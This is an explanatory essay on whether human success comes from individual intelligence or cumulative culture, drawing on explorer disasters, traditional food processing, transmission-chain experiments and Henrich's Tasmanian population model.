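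Writers usually contrast Franklin with Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on King William Island from 1903. Amundsen sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs, and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. But he could also learn from half a century of exploration after Franklin, so Ross is the fairer comparison. Both Ross and Amundsen had far fewer men to feed than Franklin did, and Amundsen had only six companions.

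Franklin's crew may have been too large to survive there, whatever they knew. The whole community that helped Ross was smaller than the party that walked away from Franklin's ships, and Bayne says it was as many people as that harsh country could support. If the 105 men had obtained all of Ross's salmon, and the fish weighed five pounds each, like those he bought the year before, each man would have had about 133 pounds. That is half a pound a day for nine months, which might have held off scurvy but would not have been enough to live on. Boyd and colleagues call the island rich in animal resources, but Bayne says the west and south coasts, where the sailors walked, had almost none.

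Bayne thinks the sailors could have done better by going the other way round the island in small groups, towards villages where people had known Ross. Better local knowledge would probably have saved some of them, but probably not all 105.

*Going native in the north* (Cavell, 2009) tested the common assumption that British prejudice kept Franklin's crew from living like the Inuit. Because no detailed records of the expedition survive, it relied on the British press of the time. In the early 1850s, most periodical writers assumed that Franklin's men had adopted Inuit ways to survive, and saw nothing shameful in it. This makes a general cultural taboo unlikely, although the views of journalists in London are weak evidence of what sailors did on the ice. Bayne's more practical explanation is that Franklin had no interpreter and his ships were meant to supply everything the men needed.

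### Nardoo at Cooper Creek

Party size cannot explain the deaths of Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills in Australia. Burke had no experience of exploration. According to the National Museum of Australia, he left Melbourne in August 1860 with an oak table, 27 camels and 50 gallons of rum to revive the camels. He, Wills, John King and Charles Gray reached the Gulf of Carpentaria, on the north coast, and turned back. Gray died of malnutrition on the way back. In April 1861 the other three reached their depot on Cooper Creek about nine hours after their colleagues had given up waiting and left.

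The Yandruwandha, who lived along the creek, gave them food, including bread made from the nut-like spore cases of nardoo, a water fern. When the Yandruwandha moved on, the explorers kept gathering nardoo themselves, and it became their main food. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, and a lack of that vitamin causes beriberi. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant", apart from the weakness. He and Burke died within days of each other at the end of June. King found the Yandruwandha again, who cared for him until a relief party came in September.

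Accounts differ on what the explorers did wrong and why they died. The museum says the Yandruwandha removed the enzyme when they prepared nardoo, but Burke and Wills ate the nardoo raw. *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, by the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, says the Yandruwandha's method only partly neutralised the enzyme, and their varied diet also protected them. The museum attributes the deaths to malnutrition, hastened by beriberi, while the Friends think the men probably died of beriberi.

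If preparation alone made nardoo safe, Burke and Wills died because they did not know how to prepare it. If the rest of the diet mattered as well, they also needed to know how to find and catch other foods. Reasoning would hardly have helped them in either case, because nobody knew about vitamins in 1861 and nardoo satisfied their hunger, so they had no obvious reason to suspect it. The Yandruwandha did not know about vitamins either, but got them through their way of life.

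King may have survived because the Yandruwandha fed him, not because they taught him anything. He told an inquiry that they felt sorry for him and gave him "plenty to eat". Burke's party had met earlier offers of help with suspicion and sometimes hostility, so bad relations may have deprived them of food as well as knowledge.

### Palm nuts in the Darien

Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, adds a case from the tropics, where he thinks humans should do best if evolution has suited them to live anywhere unaided. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama to look for a canal route. They were experienced frontiersmen, and they ignored the advice of the local Cuna. When their fishhook broke, they failed to make another that worked, or usable spears, fish traps and canoes. The Cuna signalled with drums, but Strain's men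 tried to signal between groups with gunshots, and the forest absorbed the high-pitched sound. Several times the men fell ill from eating poisonous plants and animals, including a toad.

Six men died of hunger or poisoning. A British survey team, travelling in Cuna canoes with Cuna guides, rescued the other 21. Henrich concludes that people would lose a survival contest in the Darien even to monkeys from another forest. Nobody has tested this, and most of Strain's party did stay alive. They found their own food, mainly palm nuts, though the nuts damaged their teeth and gave them terrible constipation. They were also trying to cross the isthmus, so they had less chance to learn about the place than if they had intended to stay.

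### How much the failures prove

Boyd and colleagues say that the "lost European explorer experiment" has been repeated many times, but they do not count the results. Writers tend to choose disasters, so their few examples cannot show how often clever newcomers fail. To find that out, someone would have to list every stranded party, including those that hunted deer and walked home, and compare those that had local help with those that did not.

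But a few clear failures are enough to refute the idea that intelligence always suffices. Franklin, Burke and Strain all led intelligent men who had strong reasons to succeed. Some of the contrasts also occur within a single expedition, so they depend less on the choice of famous disasters. King recovered when he rejoined the Yandruwandha. Scurvy grew worse among Ross's men after they lost touch with the Inuit, though the expedition's shrinking supplies would also have contributed.

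The cases are weaker evidence for premise 2, that no one could work out how to live in such a place over a lifetime. The explorers had only months or a few years, and they were often hungry, sick or trying to leave. Boyd and colleagues also cite longer-term evidence from isolated groups such as the Polar Inuit and the Tasmanians, who lost useful tools and did not reinvent them.

The first people to live in the Arctic are a problem for premise 2, because they had no one like the Netsilik to teach them. Boyd and colleagues could answer that people spread north from the tropics over thousands of years, bringing clothes and hunting methods that already worked in slightly milder places and changing them a little at a time. Franklin's men skipped those steps. This is a good answer, but somebody still had to solve new problems at each step, and the expeditions don't show how much of that work was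 reasoning and how much was luck.

### What copying adds

Pinker's allies H. Clark Barrett, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby offered their own explanation for social learning in 2007. They argued that once one person works out a solution, everybody else can learn it with little effort, so knowledge accumulates. Boyd and colleagues reply that easier learning alone would not make a population any better adapted.

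Suppose that behaving correctly for the present conditions earns 10 points, and that someone who works out the correct behaviour alone loses 3 points in doing so, for a score of 7. A copier avoids that loss. While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy somebody who is right, so they average close to 10 and copying spreads. As it spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, and more of them end up with a behaviour that suited an earlier time or a different place. Copying stops spreading once copiers are right only 70% of the time, because they then average 7, the same as people who learn alone. The whole population now averages 7 points, as it would have if nobody had copied.

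Copying raises the average only if it helps the population produce better information. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. People can trust their own observations when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. They can copy a fairly good bow and make small improvements to it, which is much easier than designing one from scratch. They can also copy the best bow, including its useless features, without knowing which feature makes it shoot farther.

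The kayak keel in West Greenland developed through a mix of these processes and reasoning. Hunters could not shoot from a kayak because it veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder, but the plate was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied him, made crude versions and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates happened to keep the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and other hunters improved them over the next fifty years.

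Boyd and colleagues stress that the best part of the design was an accident. But Reimer had noticed a problem, guessed at its cause and tested two solutions, much as the Yanomamö hunter did with his vine. Judging when evidence is clear and recognising an improvement also take intelligence. Richerson and Boyd later said that individual intelligence plays a key role in the evolution of sophisticated traditions. The two theories are therefore closer than their names suggest, but they still differ on how well people usually understand the methods they live by. Pinker's theory implies that somebody usually worked out why a method works, whereas Boyd and colleagues expect that often nobody did.

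### Perreault's 88 million years

Premise 4 compares humans with other animals. Boyd and colleagues observe that chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and that monkeys are much smarter than opossums, yet none of these animals has spread across the world. They conclude that greater intelligence does not bring a wider range. But intelligence might have little effect on range until it reaches a human level, and a large effect after that. Pinker concedes that statistical comparisons across species can't settle such questions because humans are too unusual. People differ from other apes in intelligence, language, cooperation and culture all at once.

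Charles Perreault, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, has nevertheless tried to quantify the human advantage. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), he found that human technologies change faster than animals' bodies, even after he allowed for differences in generation time. In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), he asked how long an ordinary group of mammals would take to spread as widely as people have.

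According to his university's article *How humans took over the planet* (ASU News), Perreault gathered range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammals and combined the species into genera, families and orders. He then modelled how the size of a group's range relates to three signs of how much it has evolved: its age, its number of species and its variety of body sizes. From these relationships he estimated that a typical group would need about 88 million years of evolution to cover the 51 million square miles that humans occupy. It would also need to form some 2,200 species, Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* reports. Humans covered that area in about 300,000 years as a single species. Grey wolves, the next most widespread mammal species, cover half as much land.

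The ratio of nearly 300 is measured from the origin of *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago. Henrich estimates that our lineage has been hunting and gathering for roughly two million years. Measured over that period, humans were about 44 times as fast as an ordinary mammal group. It is still hard to see how genetic adaptation could account for such a large difference.

Perreault also compared the ranges of species with the territories of human cultural groups and found that humans are generalists as a species but specialists as groups, each suited to its own surroundings. This fits what happened to the explorers. Scientific American remarks that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari might not last long in Greenland, nor the Inuit in the Kalahari.

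Perreault takes his estimate as a measure of what culture adds to genetic evolution, but it does not separate the effect of culture from the effects of other unusual human traits. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the cause could be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture of them. A species of highly intelligent loners who each invented everything for themselves would also have spread in less than 88 million years. Pinker and Boyd's team both expect people to spread much faster than their genes could change, so the estimate cannot be used to tell which of them is right.

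The timing of the expansion may be better evidence. Humans began to live in a much wider range of habitats about 70,000 years ago, when the species was already more than 200,000 years old. If individual intelligence was enough, it is puzzling that this took so long. The researcher Manica suggested to The New York Times (2025) that African populations had come into closer contact and begun to exchange more ideas. That is a guess, and people may have become more intelligent in ways that skulls don't show.

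## Practices that work although their users cannot explain them

Boyd's team expects that people often use methods nobody understands, and some of the clearest cases come from cooking. A practice is causally opaque if it works but its users cannot explain why, or explain it wrongly. For example, Fijian custom forbids pregnant women to eat shark, which contains chemicals that can cause birth defects. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, an essay on Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, recounts that when anthropologists pressed the women for a reason, the women eventually said that the baby would be born with shark skin.

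Most city dwellers couldn't explain how a treatment plant makes water safe, but an engineer could, and she would object if someone proposed using less chlorine to save money. When nobody understands a practice, nobody knows enough to object to a change like that. A cook who drops a step and sees no ill effects will reasonably conclude that the step was useless. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people can successfully copy a technique they don't understand while their situation stays the same, but often need to know why it worked to adapt it to new materials or a new place.

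A finished product may not reveal every step in making it. A flat loaf of manioc bread, for example, doesn't show how long the pulp stood before baking. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, which studied people making baskets, attributes novices' success partly to reasoning about cause and effect, but notes that working backwards from an object is less plausible when it is hard to see how the object was made.

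### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy South American root. Its bitter varieties contain a compound that releases cyanide when the root's cells break. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon rely on these varieties, and the women spend about a quarter of their day making them safe. Henrich describes their method in a passage that the *Book Review* quotes. Chemists can now say what each step does:

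1. The women scrape and grate the roots. This breaks the cells and lets an enzyme in the root reach the compound and begin turning it into cyanide, which can then escape.
2. They wash the pulp and separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. The water carries off much of the poison.
3. They boil the liquid to make a drink, which drives off the cyanide.
4. They leave the fibre and starch for two more days, so the enzyme has time to break down more of the compound.
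5. They bake the fibre and starch, and the heat removes more of the remaining cyanide.

Boiling alone makes bitter manioc roots less bitter and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea, but it leaves enough cyanide to cause goitre and nerve damage in people who eat them for years. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the whole procedure is meant to remove the bitterness. She tries a shorter recipe, finds that the bitterness still goes, and has more time for her children. Her experiment is sensible, but she can't tell from the taste how much cyanide remains. Years or decades later the family falls ill, and by then nobody connects the illness with the recipe.

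Some villagers in Bandundu, in what was then Zaire, took such a shortcut when a new road made it profitable to sell manioc in the capital. They cut the soaking time from three days to one. Researchers including the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling linked short soaking to outbreaks of konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs. Konzo can follow weeks of heavy exposure, so the harm can come faster than in Henrich's story.

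Henrich's main evidence that the method is hard to rediscover comes from Africa. The Portuguese brought manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian method. The plant grows well in poor, dry soil and became a staple, but hundreds of years later many people still have low levels of cyanide in their blood or urine. Some African groups have developed effective methods, which are spreading slowly. Henrich says Amazonian societies, by contrast, show no sign of chronic poisoning.

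The comparison is suggestive, but the two populations differ in more than their recipes. The body uses sulphur from protein to dispose of cyanide, and Tukanoans eat a good deal of fish, while konzo mostly affects very poor people who eat little besides manioc. Hunger and war also lead people to shorten the processing. Some of the African poisoning is therefore probably due to poverty and poor diets, and would have occurred even if the Portuguese had passed on the recipe.

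### Maize without lime

Maize contains niacin, a B vitamin, in a form that the body can barely absorb. Ancient Mexicans soaked and cooked the grain in water with lime or burnt seashells, which releases the vitamin. Europeans took the crop home without adopting this method. People who live mostly on untreated maize can develop pellagra, which causes rashes, diarrhoea and dementia, and can be fatal.

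The *Book Review* cites official statistics showing that about three million Americans developed pellagra and up to 100,000 died. Most of the victims lived in the South. South Carolina alone counted 1,306 pellagra deaths in the first ten months of 1915.

The lack of lime can't be the whole explanation, because Southerners had eaten cornmeal made without it for generations before doctors reported epidemics in the early 1900s. The victims were mostly poor farm and mill workers who lived on cornmeal, molasses and fatty pork. People who could afford enough milk, meat and eggs were safe however they cooked their maize. New milling methods also removed the germ of the grain, and some of the nutrients with it.

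Joseph Goldberger, a government doctor, showed this by experiment. From 1914 he added such foods to the meals at two Mississippi orphanages, and pellagra almost disappeared from them. He then fed eleven prison volunteers a poor diet based largely on maize, and six developed the disease. Scientists did not identify the missing vitamin until 1937, so Goldberger had found how to prevent pellagra more than twenty years before anyone could fully explain it. This is evidence against the idea that only slow cultural change can discover remedies that nobody can yet explain.

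The lime also had uses that any cook could see. It loosens the tough hulls and helps the ground maize form a dough that holds together, so a Mexican cook who left it out would have noticed at once. Europeans, who ground their maize in mills and ate it as porridge or bread, needed these effects less. They probably dropped the lime because they knew of no other reason to use it.

### The navy's limes

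The British navy carefully tested a remedy for scurvy and later lost it. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sick sailors into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment, such as cider, vinegar or seawater. The two men who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty in six days. Lind did not know that vitamin C in the fruit had cured them, and he later recommended heating the juice down to a syrup, which destroys most of the vitamin.

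From 1795 the British navy issued lemon juice, and scurvy became rare in the fleet. In the 1860s the navy switched to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Many doctors credited the acid in the juice, and limes are at least as sour as lemons, so the switch seemed harmless. But lime juice is only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as lemon juice, and the navy's way of preparing and storing it weakened it further. Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors could eat fresh food in port before they fell ill.

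On a British expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, the ship's crew took lime juice and still developed scurvy, while the shore party ate fresh bear meat and stayed healthy. Doctors took this as evidence that scurvy came from tainted tinned meat. The inference was reasonable, but Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which sailed in 1901 with a doctor who held this theory, still suffered scurvy. The research that eventually led to the discovery of vitamin C began in 1907, when two Norwegian scientists happened to experiment on guinea pigs, which, like people, cannot make the vitamin themselves.

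The navy's sailors would have been safe if it had kept to its existing practice. But its doctors had a mistaken theory, which led them to believe that the substitute was as good as the original.

### A wheel that got faster

Historical cases rarely show what people understood while a method was improving. Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues tried to observe this directly in an experiment published in 2019. They asked French university students in Lille to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to any of twelve positions. Moving the weights towards the hub makes the wheel easier to spin, and placing them unevenly can give it a better start. The best arrangement is a compromise between the two effects.

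The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. They were paid more if they and the next person in the chain did well. Afterwards each student predicted, for each of ten pairs of wheels, which would be faster or whether they would be equally fast.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so later students closed more than 70% of the gap left by the first. Scores on the prediction test did not rise, averaging 4.60 out of ten for the first student and 4.47 for the fifth. Guessing would give about 3.3.

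In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. The wheels improved about as fast as they had without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both effects, and 18 received one that was irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory that covered only one effect tried a narrower range of wheels. They did better on test questions about that effect and worse on questions about the other. The navy's doctors had narrowed their attention in a similar way when they concentrated on acid.

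The experiment shows that a tool can improve while its makers' measured understanding stays the same, but not that they had no understanding. The students did better than chance on the test, and they concentrated on fairly promising arrangements instead of trying weights at random. Nobody worked alone through all 25 attempts, so we can't tell how much passing the wheel from person to person helped.

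### The case for technical reasoning

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, psychologists at the University of Lyon, think that technical reasoning, the ability to reason about objects, makes cumulative technology possible. In *The elephant in the room* (2020), they accept that nobody could acquire all the knowledge needed to live in any one habitat, but argue that everybody is clever enough to acquire each piece of it. With technical reasoning, someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can see that a saw might cut a board, because in both cases something hard, sharp and thin meets something softer and thicker. People use this ability to copy as well as to invent, since a learner has to work out which parts of a demonstration matter.

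Part of their evidence comes from brain injuries. Patients who struggle to use familiar tools after damage to the left side of the brain tend to struggle with new ones too, and the damage often includes the same small region of the parietal lobe. Losing memorised hand movements would explain trouble with a familiar hammer, but not with a tool the patient has never seen. In other experiments, chains of ten people built paper aeroplanes or wire towers. The learners' technical reasoning was a better predictor of how much a chain improved than their skill at working out what other people were thinking.

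Osiurak and Reynaud argue that people can reason about a tool without fully understanding it. They call the opposing assumption the "omniscient view" of technical reasoning. Infants, for example, at first expect an object to stay up if any part of it touches its support. This belief is wrong but useful, and only later do they learn that the object's weight must be balanced. The Lille students could likewise have improved the wheel by reasoning from partly correct ideas.

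That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test. If correct, partly correct and magical beliefs all count as technical reasoning, almost any improvement people make will fit the theory. It needs to predict that better reasoning leads to better tools. The aeroplane and tower chains support this prediction, though making a good paper aeroplane takes far less hidden knowledge than making manioc safe.

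Osiurak's group also repeated the wheel experiment in Lyon. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reported that understanding rose along with performance. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* found the same when participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The Lyon team had removed the "no difference" answer from the test and did not pay participants for good performance, so the two groups' results are not perfectly comparable.

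*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the wheel experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Test scores rose only slightly along the chains and were unrelated to wheel speed. The team also graded participants' written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four positions in the chain, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because participants had to compare pictures of wheels after practising building them.

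They are probably right about the test, but their own measure has a different weakness. Participants had to complete a sentence that began "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Someone who had inherited a fast wheel could describe where the weights were and earn a good grade without knowing why those positions worked, just as a Tukanoan cook could write an excellent account of how to prepare manioc without knowing why the method works. Each participant after the first also read the previous theory, so some of the improvement may have come from copying the text.

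### What Hadza bowmakers know

The Hadza of northern Tanzania make their own bows and depend on them for meat, so they have better reasons to understand their tools than students paid a few euros. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied what Hadza bowmakers know about their bows. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bowmakers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked questions such as whether a bow that is harder to draw would shoot an arrow faster, slower or at the same speed, and what would happen if the string sat farther from the wood. The researchers then compared the answers with the results of engineering tests.

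The bowmakers understood some of the trade-offs and not others. No group of experts stood out, and although Hadza boys start making bows as young as three, older men did no better than younger ones. Some design choices seemed to follow custom more than an attempt to improve performance. Harris concluded that complete understanding isn't necessary, but that some parts of the technology probably do depend on understanding, and that Pinker's theory and Boyd's need not exclude each other.

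Osiurak and Reynaud think mechanical knowledge is largely unspoken, so they would expect interviews to miss some of what the men know. A bowmaker might shave the right amount off a stave and still answer a question about it wrongly. More importantly, interviews with today's users don't show what the inventors understood. Someone may have worked out centuries ago why a feature helped, and taught others to make it without explaining why.

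### Could people have found these methods on purpose?

One objection to cultural selection is that Amazonian cooks could have discovered their method by trial and error. Boyd's team can accept this for some steps. Badly prepared bitter manioc can make people vomit and faint within hours, so the first cooks had a strong reason to experiment and could quickly judge the results. Grating and washing also produce a starch that is pleasant to eat. As with lime and maize, cooks may have pursued benefits they could see and gained protection from the slower poisoning by accident.

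Deliberate trial and copying successful people both work less well when a step's only benefit appears years later. Copying works well for bows because anyone can see which one shoots farthest. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, adds that a hunter can combine the best local bow design with the sinew plaiting from a neighbour's bow and make one better than either, without inventing anything. But if families fall ill decades after changing a recipe, when many other diseases are also present, their neighbours will struggle to tell whose recipe to copy. Selection of better recipes would then be slow and unreliable, which fits the slow spread of good methods in Africa. The paper lists as an unsolved problem whether technology usually improves only if people pass on an understanding of causes.

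Purely random changes also seem too inefficient. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, gave 1,243 people a game in which they combined items to make new ones, such as a stone axe, which they could then combine further. Some players saw pictures of real things, including stones and branches. Others saw abstract symbols, so they could not use what they knew about the objects. Players with symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from other players. In a computer simulation of a similar game, populations with both social learning and knowledge of what items are for discovered about twice as many items as those with social learning alone.

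The game favours knowledge to some extent because its designers chose combinations that make sense to people, whereas the reason for leaving manioc pulp to stand for two days is not obvious. The knowledge that helps players is also fairly shallow. Someone who knows that sharp stones cut can use that fact to make an axe without knowing why sharpness works, and people learn much of this knowledge from others. The results are therefore stronger evidence against blind variation than against Boyd's broader claim that people depend on culture they don't fully understand.

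In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Boyd said that the balance of evidence still favours his side. He cited a 2015 computer experiment with Derex, in which participants built tools to make other tools and finally a virtual totem pole. People who could learn from others had a greater advantage on more complicated tasks. This is good evidence for social learning, but it doesn't show whether participants understood what they learned, because people can also pass on explanations.

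Whether people can improve a tool without understanding it may depend on the kind of improvement. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) distinguishes refining a tool from making it exploit a new physical effect. An ape could sharpen a stick into a spear by biting it, but crushed, damp fibres would eventually limit the point. To improve it further, the ape would have to cut the wood with a stone edge, and later perhaps harden the tip with fire. The wheel experiment involved only refinement, since the students could not add anything to the wheel. It gives little reason to think that people could invent a bow the same way, because a bow combines several effects.

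The best candidates for blind selection are practices whose users cannot have been aiming at the benefit. Kantu farmers in Borneo choose where to plant by watching and listening to birds. Henrich, quoted in the *Book Review*, thinks this makes their choices effectively random and stops them from crowding onto last year's best land or assuming that a recently flooded spot is safe. He says the custom has spread since the seventeenth century among the farmers who would benefit most from it, and is rare among those who irrigate their rice. This pattern would be hard to explain as the result of deliberate experiment. But the passage contains no harvest figures showing that farmers who follow the birds do better, and neighbouring peoples can share a custom for many other reasons.

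Alexander concludes that, for most of history, "using reason would get you killed". The manioc case partly supports this, but traditional practices also killed people. Physicians bled feverish patients for some two thousand years, and anyone who questioned the practice would have heard that it had always been done. Patients could not easily tell a useless old treatment from a vital one, because that required someone to give it to some people, withhold it from others and wait long enough to compare them.

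## How a population loses a skill

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland once hunted from kayaks, shot game with bows and caught fish with leisters, which are pronged spears. By the 1850s they had none of these tools. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who had known how to make these tools. The survivors remembered kayaks but could not build them. Without kayaks or bows, they spent their summers mostly catching birds.

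About 1862, a small group of Inuit from Baffin Island, led by a man named Qitlaq, reached the Polar Inuit and stayed for several years. The Polar Inuit learned to make all three tools again. Mathiassen, in *Ethnology of the Greenland Eskimos*, describes their later kayaks as the same clumsy type used on Baffin Island, which suggests that they copied the visitors' design rather than recovering their own. They could make the tools once someone showed them how, so a lack of reasoning ability had not been the obstacle.

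Mathiassen gives a different account of how the Polar Inuit lost the tools. He says archaeologists found that people in the district had once used them, then went without for several hundred years, probably because they had so little wood. If he is right, the epidemic came far too late to cause the loss, and the Polar Inuit of the 1850s can have known of kayaks only from stories. They found enough wood for kayaks once the migrants had taught them how to build them, which suggests that scarcity was not the only cause. But wood may have become easier to get by then, because ships had been calling on that coast since Captain John Ross met the Polar Inuit in 1818. Both causes could also have worked in turn. People could have stopped building kayaks because they lacked wood, and after the last builders died, nobody would have known how to build one when wood became available again.

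### Copying the best fishhook maker

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposed that a group can lose a skill without any epidemic, even if everybody learns from the best teacher available. In his model, each person has a score for a skill, such as making fishhooks. In every generation, N learners try to copy the person with the highest score. Most of them do worse than she does, because the work is hard and watching her doesn't reveal everything. But they make different mistakes and try different things, so occasionally someone does better. The learner with the highest score then teaches the next generation.

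Two quantities describe the copying. The first, α, is how far the most common result falls below the teacher's score, and the second, β, is how widely the results spread. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The average of this curve lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the teacher. The best of N people, meanwhile, scores about β ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Average skill rises if the teacher's lead over her own generation is larger than the amount an average learner loses in copying her. The change in each generation is therefore

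−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Suppose α is 8 and β is 1. An average learner ends up 7.42 points below the teacher. In a group of 1,000 learners, the best person is only 6.91 points above average, so the next generation is about half a point worse. In a group of 4,000, the best person is 8.29 points above average, so the next generation is 0.87 points better. Gains and losses balance at about 1,670 learners, where ln N is 7.42.

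The larger group's members are no cleverer than the smaller group's. In either group, a learner has about one chance in 3,000 of surpassing the teacher. At least one learner does so in 28% of generations when there are 1,000 learners, and in 74% of generations when there are 4,000.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 1,000 learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners |
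|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +0.48 | +1.87 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −0.52 | +0.87 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −1.52 | −0.13 |

Changes are in units of β. Each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. A group that shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 would keep getting better at the easiest of these skills but lose the middle one. *Model 9*, a programming tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, simulated the easiest and hardest skills for groups of up to 5,000 and found the same pattern.

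In the simulation, average skill rises or falls forever, which Mesoudi points out is unrealistic. Real skill cannot fall below zero, and Henrich supposed that people would switch to a simpler tool before it did. A more serious problem in applying the model to history is that nobody knows α and β for prehistoric tools. An error of 1 in α/β changes the population threshold nearly threefold, so the model cannot predict which tools a thousand people could keep, only that the hardest should be lost first.

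### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea covered the land bridge and left a strait 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, by Henrich's count. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Aboriginal people on the other side of the strait had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and many-pronged fishing spears.

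The Tasmanians' ancestors seem to have made some of the missing things. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones in deposits seven thousand years old. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and soon afterwards the bone tools disappeared. People had probably used some of them to sew warm clothes. Their loss might explain why Tasmanians wore loose wallaby skins while people in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks. Fish had supplied roughly a fifth of the islanders' meat, but fish bones disappeared from their sites about 3,800 years ago.

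About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich left out the children, assumed that men and women learned different skills, and estimated that any one skill had about 1,000 learners. Before the sea rose, the Tasmanians' ancestors could have learned from people all over southern Australia. Henrich also notes that Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer over the same period, which fits the prediction that simple skills can improve while harder ones decline.

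Other archaeologists had suggested that the Tasmanians gave things up for good reasons, perhaps because seals were a better source of food than fish, or because grease and ochre kept out the cold better than wet clothes. Henrich replied that people in similar places made different choices. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is ten degrees farther from the equator and has the same cold winds. Its people also hunted seals and gathered shellfish, but they evidently found it worthwhile to fish with lines, spears and nets, sew capes and moccasins, and make bone-tipped arrows by a process with fourteen steps and seven tools.

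There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, which fits the model. But doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the change per generation, so numbers alone probably don't account for such a large difference. Contact with other groups may matter more. The Fuegians shared basket designs, cradles and clothing styles with people along the Chilean coast. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia, outnumbered the Tasmanians, at about 5,500, but had little contact with the mainland, which they apparently believed was the land of the dead. In a comparison of the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for last place. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models another benefit of contact, which is that people from separate groups can combine their inventions into new ones.

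### Did the Tasmanians lose anything difficult?

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that the archaeology does not support Henrich's account. Bone points, the paper says, are the only artefact that Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they gave up bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, made necklaces of pierced shells and learned a large repertoire of songs and dances. If a population loses its hardest skills first, Tasmanians should have kept making bone points for much longer.

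This objection is strong because the absence of a tool that nobody in Tasmania ever made, such as the boomerang, is not evidence of decline. Mainlanders may have started using some of their tools only after the strait had formed. Henrich had said that a tool the Tasmanians never developed is as puzzling as one they lost, and his model does predict that small groups will be slow to develop hard skills.

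Henrich could argue that the important loss was the skill of sewing fitted cloaks, which is harder than grinding a bone awl, and that people who had forgotten how to sew them had less use for awls. That may well be so, but it relies on clothes that archaeologists have not found. The claim that the islanders lost the skill of fishing is also disputed. One researcher has proposed that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, but the later layers contain seal bones without fish bones. The two sides also disagree about Tasmanian boats. Vaesen and colleagues list "seaworthy bark canoes" among the islanders' difficult skills, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled through cold water.

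In their reply, Henrich and eight co-authors left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on this one example. The theory can stand without Tasmania, although that example made it famous.

### Who learns from whom

Vaesen's team also objected to the assumption that everybody copies the best person. In small societies, children seem to learn mostly from their parents. If everyone copies a parent or the majority, group size has no effect on skill. If people copy at random, group size matters only within a certain range. The anthropologist Dwight Read had already attacked the model and its use in Tasmania. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, one of his contributions to a long exchange with Henrich, says that theories of this kind plainly contradict the data on hunter-gatherers.

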